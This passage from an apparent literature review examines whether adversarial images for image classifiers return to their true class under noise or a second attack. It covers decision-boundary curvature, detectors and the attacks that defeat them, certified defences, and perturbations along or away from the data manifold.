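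DeepFool makes one untargeted image per original, so its figures are easier to interpret. The true class won for 66% of its images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The lower MNIST rate is consistent with the long second perturbations that DeepFool's MNIST images needed in Morimoto and colleagues' tests.

The other attacks rank as their depth would suggest, and JSMA and the L0 version of CW again tend to overshoot. Cao and Gong used BIM to search for the smallest budget, but with a fixed step of 1/256 per value. On CIFAR-10, one such step can cover an L2 distance of 0.22, more than the average total CW perturbation of 0.19, which may be why the vote worked poorly on BIM images there but not on MNIST. The FGSM rates look better than they are because the targeted version reached its target on the ordinary network in only 38% of attempts on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

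### How much a won vote shows

A typical point in these cubes is much farther from the adversarial image than the original image is. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.64 away, more than three times the average distance to the original. On MNIST it is about 4.8 away, compared with 2.0 for the original. The vote therefore reflects the labels at these larger distances, and the share of points with each label could be quite different closer to the adversarial image.

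On CIFAR-10, the vote is a fair test of whether the boundary is flat, and the result shows that it isn't. But a very slight curve is enough to produce this result. In the second attacks by Morimoto and colleagues, CW images on CIFAR-10 were about 0.0003 past the boundary. At that distance, and with noise of length 0.64, an average curvature of 0.0015 is enough to give the true class a majority. A sphere with that curvature has a radius of almost 700, thousands of times the length of the perturbation. The average curvature would have to be about 50 times greater for nine in ten points to have the true class.

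The true class could win the vote with 51% of the noisy copies or 99%, and Cao and Gong did not give the margins for their 100-image tests. It could also win with flat boundaries where three classes meet, since the wrong class may fill only a narrow wedge there. The curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured around CIFAR-10 images makes curved boundaries the more likely cause, but the vote alone cannot show which explanation is right.

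The MNIST vote is a weaker test because its noise is not symmetric. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, and a black pixel can only get brighter, so within the cube it takes a value between 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 on average. If 600 of the 784 pixels are black, the sampled points share a shift towards grey with an L2 length of about 3.7, nearly twice the length of the CW perturbation. This shift can move most of the points across a flat boundary. The true class is the most common label in the cube, but the cube is not centred on the adversarial image, so its label shares do not show that the boundary curves around that image.

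### Changes in the scores under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to images made by an attack with a fixed budget. Their default attack was PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, the smallest budgets that fooled the networks on almost every image. On CIFAR-10, noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but never made it the highest. Adding noise and taking the network's new label therefore does not generally recover the true class of these images.

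They looked instead at the direction in which noise moves the scores. Let y be the network's current label for image x, z another class, f the logits and η a random perturbation. The statistic starts from the change in the gap between the two scores:

g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

The method then works as follows:

1. Before any attack, measure the mean and standard deviation of g for natural images of class y, separately for each z.
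2. For an incoming image, average g over many noisy copies, subtract that mean and divide by that standard deviation.
3. Flag the image as adversarial if the result for any z exceeds a threshold, set so that the test flags only about 1% of natural images.
4. Choose as the corrected class the z that exceeds its threshold by the most.

Adding noise to the altered 8 raises the score of 8 relative to 3 by more than adding noise to a genuine 3 does. The method therefore flags the image and corrects its label to 8, even if the network still outputs 3 for every noisy copy. In their main experiments, Roth and colleagues replaced the last step with a small classifier for each label y. They trained these classifiers on PGD images, with the standardised values for all the other classes as input.

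| Dataset and network | Adversarial images flagged | Natural images flagged | Accuracy on attacked images after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 99.1% | 0.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 95.0% | 0.8% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 93.8% | 1.4% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, five networks | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% | not tested |

The four-layer network correctly labelled only 73.5% of natural images, so 67.6% is close to the highest accuracy it could reach. Without the correction, the three CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled 2.6% to 14.5% of the attacked images.

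These rates do not measure how many nearby points have the true class, because noise can shift the scores towards that class even far from the boundary, where every noisy copy keeps the wrong label. If the scores were linear, noise would raise and lower the gap equally often, and g would average zero however far the image was from the boundary. A consistent drift towards the true class therefore means that the scores curve in its favour around the adversarial image, which is indirect support for a curved boundary.

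Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial images were further from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. However, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset, so Roth and colleagues expected noise to favour the original class over any other.

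They also plotted the average probability of the true class on planes through an adversarial image and its original, and described the adversarial image as inside a cone, statistically "surrounded" by the true class. The probability rises to the sides of the attack's direction. But the average probability can rise considerably without changing the label, and under plain noise it did not rise enough to change it.

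The seven-layer network flagged 91.6% of CW images and 4.8% of natural images, and its accuracy on CW images after correction was 77.9%. The method thus worked better on PGD images than on CW images, the reverse of the order found with second attacks and with Cao and Gong's vote. Roth and colleagues had calibrated the method on PGD and thought that calibrating it on L2 attacks would probably help. The reversal also fits the idea that their statistic responds to something other than closeness to the boundary. An attacker can exploit the method's reliance on familiar attacks, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later work exposed flaws in the test.

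More recent evidence also suggests that fixed-budget images can be stable under weak noise. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to short descriptions of the possible classes. They added uniform noise to PGD images from datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured how far the model's internal representation of each image moved, relative to the representation's length. With noise of up to 1 or 4 brightness levels, the representations of adversarial images moved unusually little compared with those of natural images. With stronger noise, they moved disproportionately more. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and use it to decide which images to attack a second time.

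They contrast this with Wu and colleagues' finding that small perturbations disturb adversarial images more than natural ones. The two findings may both be right, because Wu and colleagues worked mainly with an adversarially trained network and CLIP had no such training. One would expect an image well inside the wrong class to move only slightly in the representation, but a small movement does not show that the label stays the same.

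### Large regions and local minorities

Tabacof and Valle's "relatively dense regions" are compatible with Cao and Gong's true-class majorities because the two findings concern different distances. Judging by the length of the CW perturbations, the noise in Cao and Gong's cubes has about 6 times the attack's variance on MNIST and 11 times on CIFAR-10. Tabacof and Valle also found that adversarial images lose their wrong label under noise much stronger than the attack. They inferred the dense regions from results with weaker noise, at distances that Cao and Gong did not sample.

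The attack matters as much as the distance. The next table shows the share of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image expected to have the true class, calculated from the formulas for flat and curved boundaries. It compares an image 0.0003 past the boundary, as in a CW attack, with one 0.37 past it, as in Roth and colleagues' PGD attack. The average curvature of 0.05 is illustrative, not measured.

| Length of noise | Depth 0.0003, flat | Depth 0.0003, curvature 0.05 | Depth 0.37, curvature 0.05 |
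|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.19 | 47% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.64 | 49% | 81% | 0% |
| 1.74 | just under 50% | 99% | 0% |

With the same boundary, nearly all the points at a distance of 1.74 from the CW image have the true class, but almost none of those around the PGD image do. The noise added to the PGD image would need a length of 3.8, or about 18 brightness levels per value, for most of the points to have the true class. That is six times as strong as the noise in Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 cube, which was the most their network could take without losing accuracy on natural images. Noise that strong would probably push many copies into a third class first, which would explain why the true class never ranked first for Roth and colleagues.

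For CW images on CIFAR-10, the true class makes up the largest share of randomly sampled points at about three times the adversarial image's distance from the original. There is no comparable figure for ImageNet. Tabacof and Valle's plots suggest that the wrong class persists longest there as noise increases, but they cover only 25 photographs and one network from 2013.

### Probabilities of error within a neighbourhood

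Several recent papers define robustness as a probability over nearby points instead of the absence of any adversarial image. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the probability that the true class's logit stays highest when a random perturbation is added to a natural image. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) proposes "tower robustness", the probability of a correct label at a random point near a random image from the dataset. Both measures use points around natural images, so a high score does not determine which labels occur around adversarial ones.

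The definitions would carry over to adversarial images with little change. Tower robustness does not require the network to label the central image correctly, so one could centre the neighbourhood on the altered 8 and still count the points labelled 8. Mu and Lim raise the case of a mislabelled image with a correctly labelled neighbour, and ask whether the mislabelled image should count as adversarial relative to that neighbour.

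They also recommend an exact binomial test over the usual approximations, which can mislead when samples are small. With 100 noisy copies of an adversarial image, the test would support the claim that the wrong class is a minority at the 5% level only if 41 or fewer copies kept the wrong label.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) calculates, but does not measure, the chance that an attack survives added noise. The paper assumes that adversarial points are rare near the natural image and models them as an isolated ball centred on the attacked image. For a given volume, a ball is the shape that noise is least likely to leave, so the calculation gives an upper bound on the chance that the attack survives. The bound is only as reliable as the assumed volume, and a wrong class that is rare around the natural image can still fill about half of the space around a minimal adversarial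 image.

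## Adversarial images made to resist return

CW stops at the decision boundary because its objective does not reward going further. An attacker who expects noise or a second attack can change the objective so that it does. Testing whether the resulting images still return to their true class would show whether return is a property of adversarial images in general or only of attacks that stop early.

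### Making the surrounding points wrong too

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack called OptMargin to beat Cao and Gong's region vote, which outputs the most common label in a cube around the image. OptMargin minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σᵢ max(true class's logit at x′ + vᵢ − highest rival logit at x′ + vᵢ, 0)

Each vᵢ is a fixed shift: 19 point in random, mutually perpendicular directions, and the twentieth is zero. The sum therefore reaches zero only when the true class no longer leads at the adversarial image or at any of the 19 points around it. With the zero shift alone, the formula would be ordinary untargeted CW. The nonzero shifts had an L2 length of 8.4 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10, whereas typical points in the vote's cubes were 4.8 and 0.64 from the center.

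He et al. tested the vote on 100 images from MNIST, 100 from CIFAR-10 and 450 from ImageNet. The table gives the L2 lengths of the perturbations and the share of images that the vote labelled correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of CW perturbation (κ = 0) | 2.05 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Length of OptMargin perturbation | 4.42 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Vote correct on natural images | 99% | 93% | 66% |
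| Vote correct on CW images | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| Vote correct on OptMargin images | 1% | 5% | 16% |

The ImageNet results, which He and colleagues call preliminary, add a case that Cao and Gong did not test. A typical point in the ImageNet cube was at a distance of about 6 from the CW image, 22 times as far away as the original image. The true class still won the vote almost as often as it did for natural images.

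OptMargin's perturbations were 2.2 times as long as CW's on MNIST, 1.4 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 times as long on ImageNet. The formula for curved boundaries explains why a small increase is enough on CIFAR-10. If all of the extra length there, about 0.07, went into depth, the true class would win the vote only where the average curvature exceeded about 0.3, compared with 0.0015 for a CW image.

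The extra length also roughly indicates the boundary's shape. If the boundary were flat, keeping all 19 shifted points in the wrong class would typically take an extra depth of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, which is close to what OptMargin used. On MNIST it would take about 0.55, but OptMargin used 2.4, which suggests that the boundary is more curved there.

### Boundaries in many directions

He and colleagues also measured how far images were from the boundary in random directions. From each CIFAR-10 image, they followed 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, checked the label at regular intervals, and recorded where it first changed and to which class. On MNIST, they followed 784 lines in both directions.

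Around ordinary CW images, most directions led to the true class within a short distance. In one example, the classifier labeled a CW image of a deer as a horse, but a short step in nearly every direction changed the label back to deer. A flat boundary would allow this in at most half of the directions, so the result is fairly direct evidence that the boundary curves around CW images. However, the checks were widely spaced, and the first on CIFAR-10 was 0.43 from the CW image, more than twice the distance to the original, so closer points remain untested.

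OptMargin images were farther from the boundary, which in a typical direction lay beyond the points sampled for the vote. On MNIST, the true class was also less common across the boundary, so noise strong enough to remove the wrong label might often produce a third digit. For example, if an 8 was misclassified as a 5, a step out of the region for 5 would less often lead back to 8.

The boundaries around OptMargin images still differed from those around natural images. OptMargin images were less stable under random noise, although no single threshold on the minimum or median distance to a boundary separated the two groups accurately on MNIST. For each image, He and colleagues also computed the largest share of directions that led to any one class. This share was especially high for CW images and much closer to the natural level for OptMargin images.

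### High confidence and random transformations

Raising CW's confidence setting κ is a simpler way to push an image deeper into a wrong class, and Rottmann and colleagues' proof does not cover the resulting images. With κ = 40, the untargeted version requires a wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's by 40, but not to exceed the other classes' logits by as much. A third class may therefore be just behind the wrong one, and a second attack could reach that class before reaching the true class.

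In He and colleagues' tests, high-confidence perturbations (κ = 40) had an average length of 6.0 on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, or 2.9 and 3.5 times the length of those with κ = 0. He and colleagues did not run the vote on the high-confidence images because the perturbations were so long. OptMargin produced images that resisted noise with much shorter perturbations. Cao and Gong had tried lengthening ordinary CW perturbations. He and colleagues report that doubling the L2 perturbations beat the vote in 63% of attempts on MNIST, and that multiplying the L∞ perturbations by 2.8 beat it in 85% on CIFAR-10.

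An attack can also optimise an image over many random transformations. Athalye and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it. At each step, the attack applies random changes to the current image, computes the gradient for each changed version, and moves the image along the average gradient.

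If the random change is added noise, EOT works much like OptMargin, except that it keeps drawing new points. It raises the average loss over these points, so some noisy copies may still return to the true class. If the changes are large shifts in brightness or position, the transformed images are far from the adversarial image in pixel space, so resistance to such changes is weak evidence about whether a small second perturbation would return the image to its true class.

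### Wrong labels with certificates

Sampling and second attacks can miss points of the true class. A certificate guarantees that every point within a stated radius has the same label, so it can rule out return within that radius.

Randomised smoothing, the most common way to obtain such certificates for L2 distance, replaces a network with a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label's share p is above one half, the certified radius is

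R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. For a flat boundary at depth d, the share is Φ(d/σ), and the formula gives back exactly d. In practice, the classifier estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee holds with high probability. According to *RRISE* (2026), this can take up to 100,000 noisy copies for one ImageNet image. A variant that also uses the runner-up's share can certify a radius even when p is below one half, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains.

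The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which assigns no point within the radius to the true class. The underlying network may still give some of those points a different label. The certificate does not depend on whether the smoothed classifier's label is correct.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used this to give mislabelled images large certificates. Their Shadow Attack minimises the network's loss for a chosen wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies. It penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, changes in the average colour, and differences between the colour channels, instead of limiting the perturbation's length. The resulting perturbation is smooth and can be long but hard to notice. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues present example images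 as evidence that people would still see the original class.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues' figures for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and 1 contradict their statement that the attacked images had larger radii on average in every setting. They tried only ten wrong classes per photograph there, which may have kept the radii down. Even so, the wrong labels had substantial certificates in every setting.

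A radius of 0.65 at σ = 0.5 means that at least about 90% of noisy copies roughly 28 away from the image have the wrong label. By contrast, the true class usually wins the vote at a distance of 0.64 around a CW image on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

The certificates also imply a minimum length for the perturbation. If the original and the altered image are both certified but with different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the images must be at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii add up to about 1.12, which is several times the length of an ordinary CW perturbation, though the attacked classifiers are different.

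Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP. These networks compute upper and lower bounds through every layer to certify that the label the network assigns stays the same within a given L∞ distance of an image. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced a wrong label with a certificate for about half of the images at a radius of 2 brightness levels, and for about a third at 8 levels. These shares come from the paper's table, but its text gives about 15% for the smaller radius.

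No point within the certified distance of those images has the true class, so neither noise nor a second attack can reach one. Adversarial images therefore do not always return to their true class within a fixed distance. However, this example comes from unusual networks. With a radius of 8 levels, they gave a correct and certified label to fewer than 30% of natural images on average.

### Stable under noise but easy to attack again

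Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, argued that it is hard to make an adversarial image that is both stable under random noise and easy to attack again, as natural images are. A minimal attack leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that noise changes the classifier's output. If the attacker moves the image farther past the boundary to resist noise, a second attack should need unusually many steps.

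Their detector therefore both measures how much the network's output probabilities change under Gaussian noise and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label to a chosen class and to any other class. It flags the image if any of these numbers is too high.

An experiment with 1,000 ImageNet photographs supported the argument. Images from an ordinary attack were near the boundary, and their response to noise made them easy to detect. Yu and colleagues then changed the attack to also reduce that response. After about 100 steps of the new attack, the noise test began to fail, but the images needed more steps to reach another class. By step 400 of the attack, the middle 40% of these step counts barely overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images.

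Yu and colleagues also tried to defeat both tests with an attack that combined four loss terms and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. At a threshold that flagged 20% of natural images, the detector caught at least 49% of the attacked images on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10. They advised against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10, where their network tolerated a tenth as much noise and natural images tend to be further from the boundary.

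An image can have both properties in a simple geometric model. Suppose the image is 0.3 inside the wrong class and the boundary is flat. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39 on a typical ImageNet input, yet 99.9% of noisy copies keep the wrong label. A gradient attack can still cross the boundary with a step just over 0.3. An attacker therefore needs to place the image at a suitable depth inside the wrong class rather than as deep as possible.

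Tramèr and colleagues searched along a line for an adversarial image that passed both the noise test and the test of distance to the boundary. They first made a high-confidence adversarial image with 100 steps of PGD, then tried points between it and the original. If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the boundary. If it was too close to the boundary to pass the noise test, they moved away. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new adversarial image.

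They also re-examined Roth and colleagues' noise statistic, which measures how far noise shifts the scores away from the current label. They split it into two parts:

average lead of class z over the current label under noise + the current label's lead over z without noise

In a CW image, the wrong class has a small lead without noise, but noise easily reverses it, which makes the first part large. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, which makes the second part large. Combining PGD with EOT makes the image more stable under noise but leaves the second part abnormally large. An image needs ordinary values for both parts to escape detection.

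Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images that resist return by matching the logits of a natural image. To make the network classify an 8 as a 3, for example, they would pick a real 3 and alter the 8 until its logits matched those of the 3. Roth and colleagues' test detected only 17% of these images when it used one kind of noise, and 10% when it used a mixture of ten. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching objective over noisy copies of the image, detection fell to zero.

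| Detector | Dataset | Detection rate in the original paper | Detection rate in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise statistic | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 0% |
| Noise and step count | CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 0% |
| Noise and step count | ImageNet | 49% | 0% |

The attack on the noise statistic always fooled the classifier. With the other detector, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. All of these attacks stayed within the original papers' perturbation limits.

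An attacker with the same budget of 8 brightness levels can make images that lack the drift towards the true class that Roth and colleagues found when they added noise to PGD images. The drift therefore depends on how the attacker chose the final image. Tramèr and colleagues expected their matching attack to work less well on adversarially trained networks, whose scores are harder to match.

The refuted implementation of Yu and colleagues' detector used raw gradients instead of the usual signs of the gradients, so the size of each step could vary by several orders of magnitude. This made the number of steps a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but left open whether that version would resist attack.

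### Defences that alter the image first

Hedge Defense and similar methods change every incoming image before classifying it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input, including several that alter the image. The table gives the accuracy of five of these on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

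| How the defence alters the image | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the new test | Network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks all classes at once (Hedge Defense) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Makes the current label more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes altered views of the image match, using other images for contrast | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes it look unattacked to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
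| Makes predictions for altered views agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Only the last method did better than the network alone, and its accuracy was still very low. The second method moves each image deeper into its current class, so it cannot correct a wrong label. It can appear to work only because it makes the gradients less useful to an attacker. An attack that uses only labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the method.

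Croce and colleagues wrote an attack on Hedge Defense that accounted for both the random starting noise and the repair steps. They made the images using a five-step version of the repair, then tested them against the full 20 steps. The next table compares these images with ones made against the network alone, for three adversarially trained networks.

| Network | No defence | Hedge, attack on the network alone | Hedge, worst case of both attacks |
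|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

Hedge Defense returned some images to their true class when the attacker ignored the defense, which raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points. The gain disappeared once the attacker took the defense into account. Points of the true class may still exist near the images that failed to return, since the test shows only that this search did not find any.

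An attacker can also exploit the change that the defence makes to an image. Croce and colleagues point out that Hedge Defense can turn a correct label into a wrong one, especially near a decision boundary. An attacker could alter an 8 so that it lies just outside the region for 3. The classifier would still label it correctly, but the defence could then move it into that region. Some standard attack software returns the original image whenever an attack fails, which hides this weakness and makes the defence look better than it is.

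More recent methods face the same problem. Xing and colleagues repair images for CLIP with a counterattack that needs no label, a small perturbation chosen to move the model's internal representation as far as possible from its starting point. *ATAC* (2025) presents another correction method for CLIP, which measures how the representation shifts when the image is transformed and corrects the image when these shifts line up. The paper also describes an adaptive attack that triggers the correction by making the shifts line up, while maximising the error of the whole procedure, including the correction.

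*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports accuracies of 3.6% and 11.3% for the original version of the last method in Croce and colleagues' comparison, under attacks that approximate its gradients. The paper also tests its own repair method against an attacker who knows the repair objective. It takes the attack's sensitivity to its settings as a sign of robustness, and argues that the repair is hard to trace because its weights change with each input. However, a poorly tuned attack would also be sensitive to its settings.

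The plain second attacks in Morimoto and colleagues' study are easier to predict. Their FGSM version, for example, increases ε in equal steps, without randomness. An attacker who knows the network and the settings can run the same procedure in advance and discard every image that returns. Randomness makes this harder, but *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that it helped only against attackers with partial knowledge, and that none of the defences studied stopped an attacker with full access.

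### The cost of resistance

Resisting return usually requires a longer perturbation than a minimal attack, but how much longer depends on the network. On adversarially trained networks, OptMargin's perturbations were 1.9 times as long as CW's on MNIST and only 7% longer on CIFAR-10. High-confidence CW attacks (κ = 40) succeeded on only 28% of MNIST images and 73% of CIFAR-10 images, and the successful CIFAR-10 perturbations were much longer, with an average L2 length of about 8.

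Whether the extra length matters depends on the attacker's limit. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, OptMargin changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 1.13 brightness levels, compared with 0.82 for CW. Both averages are well below a limit of 8 levels per value, although some individual values may change by much more than the average. The longer perturbations would hinder the attacker only if a person or a detector could notice the difference.

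He and colleagues found that a detector could still tell OptMargin images from natural ones. They trained a small neural network on the distances to the decision boundary in many directions and on how strongly a few classes dominated the other side of the boundary. When trained on OptMargin images, the detector missed 7.2% of them on the ordinary MNIST network and wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural images. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it missed 1.2% and wrongly flagged 3.6%, though the test set had only 100 pairs of images.

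The detector was much less accurate on attacks it had not been trained on. After training on ordinary CW images, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin images on the ordinary MNIST network and 56.8% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Measuring the boundaries also took up to about 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues did not attack this detector, and did not determine whether an attacker could make images whose surrounding boundaries match those of natural images.

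## How far adversarial images lie from the data manifold

An adversarial image is made by perturbing a natural image, so its distance from the nearest natural image is at most the length of the perturbation. It is less obvious which class the nearest natural images belong to, or whether the perturbation runs along the data manifold or away from it.

### The class of the nearest natural image

Suppose that natural images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that an attacker moves a handwritten 8 by a distance ε smaller than r. The altered image is less than r from the original 8. It is at least 2r − ε from every natural image of another class, which is more than r. The closest natural image therefore has the true class, even if the network misclassifies the altered image.

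Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real datasets meet this condition. For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using L∞ distance. The table shows the smallest of these distances for each dataset, next to a typical attack size.

| Dataset | Typical attack size | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
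|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Half of the smallest distance is 0.37 on MNIST, 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes. Typical attacks stay well below these limits. The margin is narrower on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the limit is 0.047 and the typical attack size is 0.031. The separation has a few exceptions. Yang and colleagues reached the SVHN figure after removing three duplicate or noisy pictures, and found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures in restricted ImageNet.

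The L∞ distances don't necessarily apply to L2 attacks. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 length of 0.33, the CW average, could in principle change a single value by 0.33, three times the limit. Roth and colleagues provide more direct evidence for PGD images on CIFAR-10. They found that the original image was about 13 times closer to the adversarial image than the nearest other image in the dataset was.

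A defender doesn't have the original and so can make little use of this, because the closest other picture may belong to a different class. The separation guarantees a minimum distance between pictures of different classes, but pictures of the same class can be farther apart than that.

The separation between classes also doesn't determine the labels that a network gives to nearby points. Yang and colleagues used the separation to prove that a robust classifier exists, by constructing one that outputs the class closest to a given point. A natural 8 is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so 8 remains the closest class. This classifier therefore has no adversarial images within r of a natural image, but ordinary networks have many on the same datasets. For PGD images on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8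 brightness levels (0.031), the closest natural image has the true class, but in Roth and colleagues' tests, noise never made that class the most probable.

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between the classifier in their proof and real networks. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from data. The paper constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack. A learning algorithm can also find a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on ordinary test data, but neither fact guarantees that training will produce a robust classifier.

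### Perturbations along and away from the manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes that training has two phases. First, the decision boundary moves very close to the whole manifold of natural images. Then shallow dents form in the boundary, leaving an 8 just above it and a 3 just below. An attacker can get the 8 classified as a 3 by moving it a short way down, across the boundary.

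The explanation for the first phase is that training mostly responds to images the network misclassifies. Each one pulls the decision boundary towards itself and slightly past, and most of these pulls are towards the data manifold. Correctly classified images don't move the boundary. In the second phase, shallow dents in the boundary are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, and this steepness also makes adversarial perturbations short.

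Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line or on a flat sheet. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. However, the distance was already small at the start.

To study perturbations of real images, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a short code of k numbers and then rebuilds the picture from it. Slightly changing one number in the code changes the rebuilt picture in one direction. Doing this for each number gives k directions, which together define a flat approximation of the manifold near that picture. Any perturbation then splits into a part within this flat approximation and a part perpendicular to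 it.

The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks. Shamir and colleagues split into two parts the perturbations from an L2 version of PGD that stopped as soon as the label changed. They also ran the attack with every step confined to one of the two parts. The table's figures for a random direction come from the number of dimensions alone.

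| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold part, share of the perturbation's length | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Same share for a random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| On-manifold part, share of the effect on the scores | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary attack | 3.6× | 6.2× | 5.7× |
| Length of off-manifold attack, relative to ordinary attack | 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.02× |

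By the Pythagorean theorem, the off-manifold part is 96% to 98% as long as the whole perturbation. If the flat piece passes through the original image, the adversarial image is almost as far from the manifold as it is from the original image. The same would usually be true of a CW image after a second attack.

However, random noise would leave the manifold in nearly the same way, because the manifold has so few dimensions. The model includes the stronger claim that networks develop gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but the evidence that this happens more than chance would produce is weak. The perturbations were closer to perpendicular than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST they were clearly further from perpendicular than a random direction, which Shamir and colleagues explain by noting that even a linear classifier does well on MNIST.

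The small effect on the scores has a similar explanation. If the scores are roughly linear and the gradient is unrelated to the manifold, the on-manifold part should produce k/n of the effect, where n is the number of pixel values. This is 2% on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures match the measurements. An attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace would need a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long, which is 7.0 times on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. The measured factors for on-manifold attacks are lower on MNIST and ImageNet and higher on CIFAR-10.

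All of these figures depend on the autoencoder. If its directions were nearly unrelated to the real manifold, the results would also be close to those for random directions. The figures depend on k too, and Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their value may be too large.

The autoencoders also cannot measure how far an adversarial image is from the manifold. The average distance between a natural image and its rebuilt version was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. The ordinary attack needed perturbations of only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. On ImageNet, the approximation therefore misses the natural image by about 260 times the length of the perturbation. (The paper also gives mean squared errors that seem to imply smaller distances, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet these would still be longer than the perturbations.)

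The pictures partly support the approximation on the smaller datasets. When an attack changed an 8 to a 2, the on-manifold part of the change darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When it changed a plane to a ship, this part coloured the grass blue. The off-manifold part looked like noise. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were generally too small to see.

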